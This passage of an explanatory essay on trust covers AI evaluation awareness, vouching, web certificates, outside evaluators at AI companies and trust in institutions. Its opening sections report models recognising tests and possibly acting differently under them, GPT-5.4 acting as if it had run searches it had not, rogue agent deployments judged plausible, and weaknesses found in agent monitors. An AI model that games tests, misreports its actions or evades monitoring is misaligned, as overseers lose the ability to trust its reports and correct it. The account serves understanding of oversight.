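A person can also behave well because someone is watching. Developers face a similar problem when they test an AI model before release. If the model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. Its developer runs 10,000 tests and finds no misbehaviour. If the model recognises 99 per cent of them, only the other 100 show how it behaves in ordinary conversations, and it has about a 37 per cent chance of behaving well in all 100. If it recognised none of the tests, it would be practically certain to misbehave at least once.

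Current models can recognise most standard tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test records as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

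A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so while working. In tests designed to find scheming, the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering mentioned an evaluation in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. Recognising a test also does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, just as an honest bookkeeper behaves the same way during an audit. But OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

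Models from more than one company have shown signs of recognising tests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a technical report published with the model, records that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects tests to become more misleading over time. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

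Developers can make tests more informative by making them resemble ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of prohibited content whose frequency changed substantially after release, while a standard set of difficult prompts did so for 7.

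Simulations can still badly mispredict a model's behaviour. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and did so 21 times as often in real use as the simulation had predicted. Williams and colleagues add that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Conversations with an older model also contain few situations in which a new model could use powers that the older one lacked.

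## How trust passes to strangers and institutions through vouching

Very few users of an AI model will test it themselves. They rely on what others report about it, as they do with most people and organisations they deal with. If it took nine good dealings to trust a stranger, someone who had 20 dealings a day would need more than 1,200 years to trust everyone in a city of a million people.

### What replaces personal experience

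The sociologist Lynne Zucker, in *Production of Trust* (1986), distinguished three sources of trust. One is past dealings, including those known by reputation, as when a shopkeeper gives credit to a regular customer. Another is characteristics in common, such as family, religion or birthplace, which people take as a sign that someone shares their expectations. The last is formal institutions, such as professional licences, escrow accounts and insurance.

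Zucker studied the United States between 1840 and 1920, when immigration, internal migration and business failures meant that people increasingly dealt with others with whom they shared no history or background. She argues that credentials, financial intermediaries and regulation spread because they gave people another basis for trust. Her evidence is indirect, since nobody surveyed trust at the time, and some of these institutions might have spread anyway as firms grew.

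The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described a more impersonal kind of trust, *system trust*, with money as his main example. A baker who accepts a banknote doesn't need an opinion of the customer. She only needs to expect that others will accept the note tomorrow. Luhmann thought system trust was easier to learn than trust in persons, because every successful payment confirms it, but harder to check. Most people assume that specialists are watching the central bank. Much of this system trust is closer to reliance than to trust, since the baker can hardly refuse the national currency.

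People can also trust a stranger because of the role that person holds. Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer (1996) asked how film crews, cockpit crews and other temporary teams manage to do risky work together before their members know each other. They called the answer *swift trust*. A captain who meets her co-pilot an hour before take-off expects the competence that a co-pilot's training and licence imply, and expects the airline to have chosen him with care. Meyerson and her colleagues drew on existing accounts of such teams and ran no experiment. Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Dorothy Leidner (1999) later followed student teams whose members lived in different countries and worked together only by computer. Some teams showed trust from the start, but it was fragile and lasted mainly where members replied promptly and took initiative.

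### How vouching works

The captain can trust her co-pilot quickly because an examiner and an airline have vouched for him. Vouching for someone means giving others your word that the person will perform. In Coleman's story of the Norwegian shipowner, the Amsterdam shipyard relied on a Dutch bank, the bank relied on Hambros, and only the manager at Hambros had to form an opinion of the owner.

Someone who relies on vouching therefore has to judge the voucher's record instead of the stranger's. Suppose half of all would-be babysitters are reliable. A careful agency accepts 90 per cent of the reliable applicants and 10 per cent of the others, so 90 per cent of its babysitters are reliable. A careless agency accepts the same share of reliable applicants but 60 per cent of the others, so only 60 per cent of its babysitters are reliable. Both agencies issue the same kind of certificate, so parents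 can tell them apart only by finding out how well each agency's babysitters have done.

An agency's record grows much faster than any one babysitter's. If an agency has 200 babysitters who each work once a week, it completes 3,000 evenings in 15 weeks, which would take one babysitter 58 years. But the agency's record describes its babysitters on average, so parents still know little about the one they get. And a certificate from an agency they have never heard of should add little to their trust, so even trust from above usually depends on someone's record.

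### How vouchers fail

People who vouch for others are often paid by them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their emissions. The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment does not isolate the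 effect of who pays.

Having more people or institutions vouch for something helps only if they make different mistakes. If three inspectors each miss a fifth of dangerous faults, and their errors are independent, a fault gets past all three less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If they all miss the same faults because they use the same faulty gauge, a fault gets past them 20 per cent of the time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main credit rating agencies made similar assumptions about house prices, so a second top rating on a mortgage security gave investors little new information.

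A voucher may also lose nothing by being wrong. A bank that guarantees a debt must pay if the debtor does not, but a manager who writes a glowing reference to get rid of a bad employee usually loses nothing. Suppose a voucher earns £1,000 for approving someone unfit, and exposure would cost it £50,000 in future business. If the chance of exposure is 1 per cent, the expected loss is £500, so the approval is profitable. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is £2,500, which is more than the voucher earns. Making vouchers easier to check can therefore deter bad approvals as much as raising the penalty.

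### Certificates on the web

Web browsers depend on vouching every time they open a secure page. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic between a browser and a bank, but it does not establish who is at the other end. Someone who controls a café's wifi could answer in the bank's place over an encrypted connection. To prevent this, the bank signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. But the browser must still find out whether a given public key belongs to the bank.

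A *certificate authority* is an organisation that vouches for that link. The bank sends the authority its public key, and the authority checks that the applicant controls the web address, for example by asking the applicant to post a particular code there. The authority then issues a certificate, a short file containing the address, the public key and an expiry date, and signs it with its own private key. Browser makers include a list of accepted authorities and their public keys in their software. When a customer visits the bank's site, the browser checks the authority's signature, the address and the date. The bank's server proves that it holds the private key matching the certificate by signing part of the exchange.

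The customer does nothing and has probably never heard of the authority. She may also think the certificate guarantees more than it does. The authority vouches for who controls an address, not for that person's honesty, so a swindler who registers an address that looks like the bank's can get a valid certificate for it.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program that offered a way to do without central authorities. Suppose Ana wants to write to Carl, whom she has never met. Ben has met Carl, looked at his passport and signed his public key. If Ana already has Ben's key and considers him careful about such checks, her program accepts Carl's key too. GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, by default accepts a key signed by one person the user trusts fully or by three the user trusts partly. Zimmermann called the resulting network a *web of trust*.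 People easily confuse whether a key is really Ben's with whether Ben is a good voucher, but the web of trust treats these separately.

The web of trust stayed small. A 2011 analysis by Alexander Ulrich and colleagues found about 2.7 million keys on public servers, but only about 45,000 belonged to the largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other. To join, people had to meet others, check each other's identity documents, and judge how carefully each acquaintance checked other people's. The software was also hard to use. Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar (1999) gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP. Only a third managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted.

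Vouching also took little effort, and nobody could punish its abuse. In 2019, attackers attached so many worthless signatures to two well-known users' keys that GnuPG could no longer handle them. Its developers then made the program ignore other people's signatures from public servers by default. The web of trust works best in groups whose members meet anyway. The volunteers who develop the Debian operating system still use it to admit new members.

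Central authorities avoided these problems by asking nothing of users, but every user then depended on every authority on the list, because any of them could issue a certificate for any address. If a browser accepts 50 authorities and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 10 per cent.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public or browser makers. The false Google certificate stayed in use until late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome detected the certificate because Google had built in a separate list of the authorities allowed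 to vouch for Google's sites. The security firm Fox-IT later traced the certificate's use to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Whoever controlled the connection could read those users' email and passwords.

Fox-IT found outdated software and weak passwords at DigiNotar, although the company had passed its outside audits. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. Before that, it had been able to hide its failure for weeks because only the victims saw the false certificates.

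Engineers at Google then designed *Certificate Transparency*, which makes authorities record their certificates in public logs. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to a log, whose operator returns a signed promise to publish it, typically within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack such promises from more than one log. To keep operators honest, each log combines short digital fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that fingerprint. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

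The logs let the owner of an address find a false certificate, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one. In 2015 Google noticed a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by a subsidiary of Symantec, one of the largest authorities. Symantec first admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec's count eventually passed 2,500. After further problems, browser makers gradually stopped accepting Symantec's certificates, finishing by late 2018. Even after the problems were known, this took more than a year because so many websites depended on Symantec to vouch for them.

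### Outside evaluators at AI companies

The companies that build AI models hold much of the evidence about how those models behave. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. In October 2026 it gave this access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI.

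According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other AI companies. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect; one difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

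OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly act against their developers' intentions. METR will study alignment and monitoring, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

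The companies keep different powers over what the evaluators publish. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it may not publish | What the company may redact | What the evaluator may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrow categories of information | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the content |
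| Apollo at OpenAI | Information from staff conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

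Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI can also affect when assessors publish, because its principles for them, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, include time to fix problems first. A short delay makes sense if outsiders could exploit a flaw, but a delay with no deadline could work as a veto.

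In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation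 has the final say over much of it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

### How far the evaluators' word can be trusted

Direct payment is a smaller problem here than it was in Gujarat. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have provided access and computing credits. METR also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

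Evaluators still need the companies' cooperation. METR is unusually open about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR says it made such choices partly because it needs good relationships with the companies. Even so, it concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

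METR has also criticised companies by name. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Updates* records that people from METR spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies.

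A voucher's record would be less informative if it only ever approved. But METR judged the risk low in both reviews, so neither company has yet had to respond to a METR finding that a valuable model was too dangerous to keep running. Good conduct so far, like that of the bookkeeper who handled only small sums, doesn't show what would happen in the most important case.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the verdicts. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the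 details are commercially sensitive and could also help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a serious reason, but the redactions still require readers to take METR's word on the evidence as well as the conclusion.

Evaluators' errors can also be correlated. METR works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could affect its findings about both. Evaluators also use AI to read more material than people could. In August, researchers who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face gave much of their analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, reported that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or incomplete. If such agents overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour, adding more of them will not help much.

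AI evaluators face different incentives from certificate authorities. Browser makers can remove a careless authority from their lists, at little loss to themselves if it is small. AI companies choose their own evaluators, so unless the law gives someone else that choice, a harsh evaluator risks losing access while a lenient one risks only its reputation. Public records of refused access and disputed redactions help outsiders notice interference, but they are much weaker than a certificate log. Google could recognize a false certificate at once because it had not requested it, but nobody can tell just by looking at a redacted paragraph whether the redaction was improper.

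Evaluators also have a harder claim to judge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could simply verify. She worries that safety standards cannot develop if the public has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. Some of the evidence will probably still stay secret, but companies could let two evaluators examine the same material separately and publish their verdicts before discussing them with each other. OpenAI has instead given its four assessors mostly different questions, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that any one of them is right.

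## Whether fair institutions create trust from above

Certificates and outside evaluators help people trust one website or one company. Fair courts and officials might have a broader effect by raising *generalized trust*, the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with them. If fair treatment by the state can change people's answers, a good deal of trust comes from above.

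### Hobbes's enforcer

David Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but the one who receives help first has nothing more to gain by returning it. The other foresees this and stays at home, so both lose their harvests. A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had proposed solving such problems with a sovereign powerful enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. If a court catches half of those who break their word and fines them more than the value of two days' work, a farmer expects to lose less by spending the day in his neighbour's field than by staying away.

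The political scientist Robert Putnam objects to this remedy in *Social Capital and Institutional Success*, a chapter of his book *Making Democracy Work* (1993). Enforcement is expensive, and a court cannot enforce an agreement unless it can find out who broke it. More seriously, people must be able to trust the enforcer. A judge who can fine a farmer can also sell him a favourable verdict, and no judge has authority over the sovereign. Hobbes thought self-interest would restrain a monarch, because a ruler is only as rich and strong as his subjects, but Putnam thinks southern Italians have learned from their history not to count on that restraint.

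Even an honest enforcer might not create much trust between the farmers. Each could attribute the other's help to the threat of a penalty, as the people who used binding contracts did in Malhotra and Murnighan's experiments.

### Putnam's Italian regions

Putnam thinks people solve the farmers' problem mainly through their ties to each other. One of his examples is the rotating credit association, a savings club found from Nigeria to Japan. Twenty members might each pay in a dollar a month, and each month a different member takes the $20. Whoever takes the first pot could stop paying, and often no court would make her continue. She keeps paying because the other members are her neighbours and customers, and they would refuse to deal with her if she stopped. Members choose each other by reputation, so a good record in one association helps a person join another.

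Putnam thinks choral societies, football clubs and cooperatives have similar effects. People who meet in several settings have more to lose by cheating and hear more about who is reliable. When a new problem comes up, they can also draw on what worked before. He expects these benefits only from *horizontal* networks, which link people of similar standing. A landlord and his tenants form a *vertical* network. A tenant can hardly punish the landlord for breaking a promise, and the tenants may have few dealings with each other.

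Italy provided a test in 1970, when it set up regional governments with much the same structure across the country. Over the next two decades, some worked far better than others. The more successful ones were mostly in the north and centre, where more people belonged to associations. Of two regions equally developed in 1970, the one with the denser network of associations grew faster afterwards. Putnam traces the difference to the Middle Ages, when many northern cities governed themselves as republics while a monarchy ruled the south.

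Since the new governments had similar structures, their formal design can't explain why some did better. But that doesn't show that the clubs made the difference. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow objected in 1996 that outsiders had ruled the south for centuries, and that how they ruled may explain why civic life there was weak. If so, bad government came first and weakened both the clubs and the trust.

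Research on individuals has not given Putnam much support either. Members of associations tend to be more trusting than other people, but perhaps only because trusting people join. Peter Nannestad concluded in a 2008 review that most studies had gone against the theory, especially those that properly accounted for this possibility. Rothstein and Stolle, in *Social Capital, Impartiality and the Welfare State*, add that some associations, such as criminal gangs and racist organisations, probably make their members trust outsiders less. They think nobody has found a good way to predict which kinds of association will build trust.

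Putnam could answer that comparing members with non-members is the wrong test. If clubs make a whole town more reliable, residents who never join one also benefit, so the two groups will look alike. Newton and Zmerli (2011), in *Three forms of trust and their association*, found support for these "rainmaker" effects in an international survey from 2005–07. In the same data, trust in people one knows seemed to be necessary but not sufficient for trusting strangers. Something else could therefore extend trust beyond acquaintances, and Rothstein and Stolle think public officials do.

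### How fair officials could make strangers seem trustworthy

*The Quality of Government and Social Capital*, also by Rothstein and Stolle, argues that trust thrives where street-level officials are effective, impartial and fair. Street-level officials are those who deal directly with the public, such as police officers and benefit clerks.

In this argument, people decide whether to trust strangers partly from their dealings with officials. A man applies for a building permit, and the clerk wants a bribe. The man may think that if even an official with a legal duty to be honest will cheat, strangers are probably no better. He may also assume that his neighbours paid bribes for their permits. Once he pays, he knows that an otherwise decent person will break the rules to get what he needs. An honest clerk gives him no reason to draw any of these conclusions. Honest police and courts give him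 a further reason to trust strangers, because they punish anyone who cheats.

People can learn a lot about officials from a few dealings. Suppose 2 per cent of clerks ask for bribes in a clean administration and 40 per cent do in a corrupt one, and a newcomer considers the two equally likely. If the first clerk she meets asks for a bribe, the chance that the administration is corrupt rises to 95 per cent. If she deals with five clerks and none asks, the chance that it is clean rises to about 92 per cent. One clerk's conduct is evidence about the others because they share rules, training and supervisors. Strangers share much less with those clerks, so the step from trusting officials to trusting strangers is the weakest part of the theory.

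The theory is about officials whose job is to be impartial, such as the police. It doesn't cover members of parliament and party leaders, because people expect them to take sides. A voter whose party loses an election learns nothing from the loss about whether the police are fair.

### Evidence from surveys

*A Blessing and a Curse?* (Robbins, 2012) used 248 national measurements of generalized trust from 74 countries between 1980 and 2009. Many countries were measured more than once, so Robbins could examine how trust changed within a country as its institutions changed. This removes the influence of lasting features such as climate or language. Trust rose with the quality of the legal system and the protection of property, and this result held up well across different methods.

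The results for welfare states were less robust. Rothstein and Stolle expect universal benefits, which go to rich and poor alike, to raise trust, partly because they give people a sense of sharing the same fate. Robbins found some evidence of this, but it depended on which countries and statistical methods were used. The measure may be at fault, since it came from an index of the size of government, and a government can spend a lot while giving benefits only to the poor. Robbins also found that trust fell as states shared power more widely, contrary to what many writers on democracy expected. The evidence that good institutions raise trust is strongest for those that protect people from being cheated.

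National averages cannot show whether the people who come to trust institutions are the same people who come to trust strangers. The political scientists Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen (2016) examined this using two Danish surveys in which the same people answered questions more than once. In the first, 1,030 people took part in 1990, and 442 of them did so again in both 1999 and 2008. In the second, people who had first answered three to nine years earlier answered again in 2011–12. Both surveys covered trust in institutions including parliament, the courts and the police.

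Sønderskov and Dinesen first found that, among people who had trusted strangers equally at the start, those who trusted institutions more went on to trust strangers more at the next interview. The estimated effect in the other direction, of trust in strangers on trust in institutions, was about half as large in one survey and practically zero in the other. They then compared each person only with themselves at other times, which rules out the influence of upbringing, genes and anything else that stays fixed. In three of four such analyses, trust in strangers rose and fell with trust in institutions. Belonging to associations had no consistent effect.

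The effects were modest. In one survey, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of trust in institutions predicted a score 3 or 4 points higher on a 100-point scale of trust in strangers. In the other, a similar difference made people about 6 percentage points more likely to say that most people can be trusted. Denmark is an unusually trusting country, but later research with Dutch and Swiss surveys also supported the theory.

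The Danish study supports the claim that trusting officials leads people to trust strangers, though an event between interviews, such as a burglary the police never solved, could have lowered both kinds of trust at once. The study doesn't test whether fair conduct makes people trust officials in the first place, because its surveys measured how much people trusted institutions, not how fairly the institutions behaved.

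In a laboratory, researchers can change the institution itself. Andrea Martinangeli, Marina Povitkina and colleagues (2020) exposed participants to different levels of embezzlement in a simulated public administration, then had them play a trust game. Participants who had experienced more embezzlement trusted other people less. The institution's conduct clearly came before the difference in trust, although a short laboratory session is a poor substitute for years under a corrupt government.

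### People who move to another country

Migration changes the institutions around people but not their upbringing. If trust comes mainly from childhood, migrants should keep the level they arrived with, and if it comes from institutions, their trust should adjust to the new ones.

Dinesen (2012), in *Does Generalized (Dis)Trust Travel?*, studied migrants from Turkey, Poland and Italy, where trust is low, to northern Europe, where it is high. They were far more trusting than similar people who had stayed behind. The difference remained when he looked only at Germany, and when he compared migrants and non-migrants who had answered in the same language. But people who emigrate may be more trusting to begin with, and matching migrants with similar non-migrants can only remove differences that the survey recorded.

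Childhood still seems to matter. Dinesen's *Where you come from or where you live?* (2013) found that immigrants' trust depended both on how trusting their country of origin was and on how free of corruption their new country was. In the most trusting countries, immigrants from outside the West did not fully catch up with the native population. His *When in Rome, Do as the Romans Do?* (2011) attributes this gap to what parents pass on to their children. Among young immigrants in Denmark, *Parental Transmission of Trust or Perceptions of Institutional Fairness* found that both their parents' trust and their own view of how fairly institutions treat immigrants made a difference. *Do Institutions or Culture Determine the Level of Social Trust?* (2013) concludes from several groups of immigrants in Denmark that institutions matter and culture does not, but this looks too strong given the other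 studies.

A harder problem is that countries with honest officials also tend to have honest residents. A migrant from Turkey to Denmark meets fairer clerks, but she also meets neighbours who are more likely to return a lost purse. In Swiss survey data, people who moved to a more trusting canton became more trusting within a few years, and people who moved to a less trusting one became less so. Their national government stayed the same, but cantons run their own police and schools, so institutions may still have played a part. The movers could also simply have been learning from their new neighbours. The same could be true of Dinesen's migrants, in which case their trust came from below.

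### Fair procedure and the police

The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied the related question of what leads people to see an authority as legitimate in Weber's sense. In 1984 his interviewers questioned 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts, and a year later they questioned 804 of them again. People's views of legitimacy depended more on how fairly they thought officials had treated them than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Tyler calls this fair treatment *procedural justice*, which means that officials let people have their say, treat them with respect, decide neutrally and show good motives. He thinks people care about it because how officials treat them is a sign of how much their community values them.

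Most evidence for the theory has the same weakness as the early work on clubs. People who already like the police may remember an officer as more polite than he was. Some research suggests that people in poorer countries care relatively more about whether the police are effective.

An experiment in Queensland, Australia, avoided the first problem by changing what officers did. Police there stop large numbers of drivers at random for breath tests. In *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, which Tyler co-wrote, Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues report that an ordinary stop lasted about 20 seconds and involved little beyond instructions for the test. At randomly chosen checkpoints, officers instead followed a script in which they greeted the driver, explained the reason for the test, invited questions, and thanked the driver for something such as wearing a seat belt.

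Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, found that drivers who heard the script were 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied with the police. At that difference, a randomly chosen driver who heard the script would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen driver who didn't about 55 per cent of the time. Drivers who heard it were also 1.24 times as likely to report that their views on drink-driving had changed. The Inter-American Development Bank points out in *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)* that nobody asked drivers for their views before the stop. Random assignment makes this less serious, because the two groups should have started out alike.

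MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried to repeat the experiment in Scotland during a Christmas road safety campaign (*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*). Scottish police are not allowed to breath-test drivers at random, so the stops were longer and more varied. The officers objected to a script, so they received a list of points to work into each conversation. They also gave drivers a leaflet.

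| | Queensland | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop | Under a minute, with little conversation | Longer, with an explanation and safety checks |
| Random assignment | 60 checkpoints | 20 police units, in matched pairs |
| Drivers who returned the questionnaire | About 13% | 6.6% (816 drivers) |
| Effect on views of the stop | Slightly better | Worse, compared with the other units |
| Effect on general trust in the police | Better | None detected |

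In the Scottish units that used the new approach, drivers' satisfaction and sense of fair treatment fell relative to the other units, mainly because ratings improved only in those other units. The result is uncertain, since a difference that large could arise by chance up to one time in ten. Still, the improvement that MacQueen and Bradford expected did not appear.

The low starting point in Queensland probably explains much of the contrast. A few friendly sentences greatly change a stop that lasts 20 seconds. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to put drivers at ease, and at least 80 per cent of drivers gave positive answers to every question about the stop, so there was little to improve. That would explain a lack of effect but not a fall. Perhaps officers working through a list sounded less sincere than officers simply talking to the driver.

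Neither trial is a strong test of whether fair treatment builds general trust in the police, because one more good encounter should hardly change the opinion of a driver who has already had many. In a similar trial in the Turkish city of Adana, which Nusret Sahin, Anthony Braga and colleagues published in 2016, drivers thought better of the stop but not of the police in general. We should expect this result from a single encounter even if years of fair treatment would have a large effect.

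### Whether the evidence still comes from below

Defenders of the view that trust comes from below can reasonably reply that even when an institution's structure is set from above, people get their evidence for trusting it from their own dealings with it. A litigant, for example, may come to trust a court after a fair hearing.

The reply explains the experiments well. The Queensland police changed how officers treated drivers in person, and the participants in Martinangeli and colleagues' laboratory experienced the embezzlement firsthand. It can also explain why adult migrants adapt, since they start dealing with new officials soon after they arrive, and why Danish adults' trust keeps changing long after childhood.

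A Danish survey from 2014 tests the reply more directly, with mixed results. *Acculturation and expectations?* (Kongshøj, 2018) compares 768 ethnic Danes with 516 immigrants and children of immigrants from Turkey, Pakistan, Iraq, Lebanon and the former Yugoslavia. About 67 per cent of the Danes trusted people they met for the first time, compared with 29 per cent of the immigrant group. Danes who expected the authorities to treat them fairly were more trusting, which is consistent with the reply. This expectation made no difference in the immigrant group, where people were more trusting if they thought the authorities were fair to "people like you".

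This last result is weaker evidence against trust from below than it seems, because a man who hears how the police treated his cousin is learning from someone else's dealings with them, which also counts as trust from below. But he may equally have formed his view from politicians' speeches or television, and the survey does not distinguish between these sources.

Kongshøj also found that immigrants who had spent a larger share of their lives in Denmark trusted strangers less. If dealings with fair officials created trust, those with the most dealings should have trusted most. Kongshøj suggests that newcomers expect little because they compare Denmark with the country they left, and that their standards rise as they settle in. Alternatively, they may start with a good opinion of the country and lose trust when they meet discrimination. Participants answered the survey only once, and only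 a third of the immigrants approached took part, so the results are inconclusive. Under either explanation, newcomers' trust was relatively high before they could have had many dealings with Danish officials.

The reply also fails to explain the trust children get from their parents, since they acquire it before they ever deal with a tax office or a court. But this trust isn't evidence for trust from above either, because no institution produced it.

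The reply's main limitation is that it works better for trust in institutions than for generalized trust, which extends to strangers. A woman whom tax officials have always treated fairly has good evidence about tax officials. If she then trusts strangers more, as the Danish panel study suggests she will, she is going beyond her own experience, because none of those strangers has done anything for her. Her experience with the institution replaces some of the experience she would otherwise need with the strangers themselves.

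How long this extra trust lasts depends on why she expects strangers to behave well. If she thinks the courts would punish them otherwise, her trust should last only as long as the courts do their job, and Hobbes was right about its source. If she takes honest officials as a sign that people in her country are honest, her trust could outlast a bad government for a while. The standard survey question does not distinguish between these beliefs, since someone with either belief can truthfully answer that most people can be trusted.

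Even the findings that favour trust from above are about how institutions act, and they give little support to the idea that an institution can gain people's trust by asking for it. The Scottish leaflet, in which the police thanked drivers for their time and explained that they were stopping cars to keep everyone safe, came closest to asking for trust. Drivers who received it were, if anything, less satisfied than those who did not.

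## What happens when a system is presumed correct by order

An institution that has not earned people's trust in a system can still order them to act as if the system were right. This is reasonable when the system has a good record that has been independently checked. The British Post Office and the Australian government gave this kind of authority to automated systems without such a record. The Post Office used a large accounting program, and the Australian scheme mostly divided people's yearly income by 26, so neither system was AI in the modern sense.

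### Horizon

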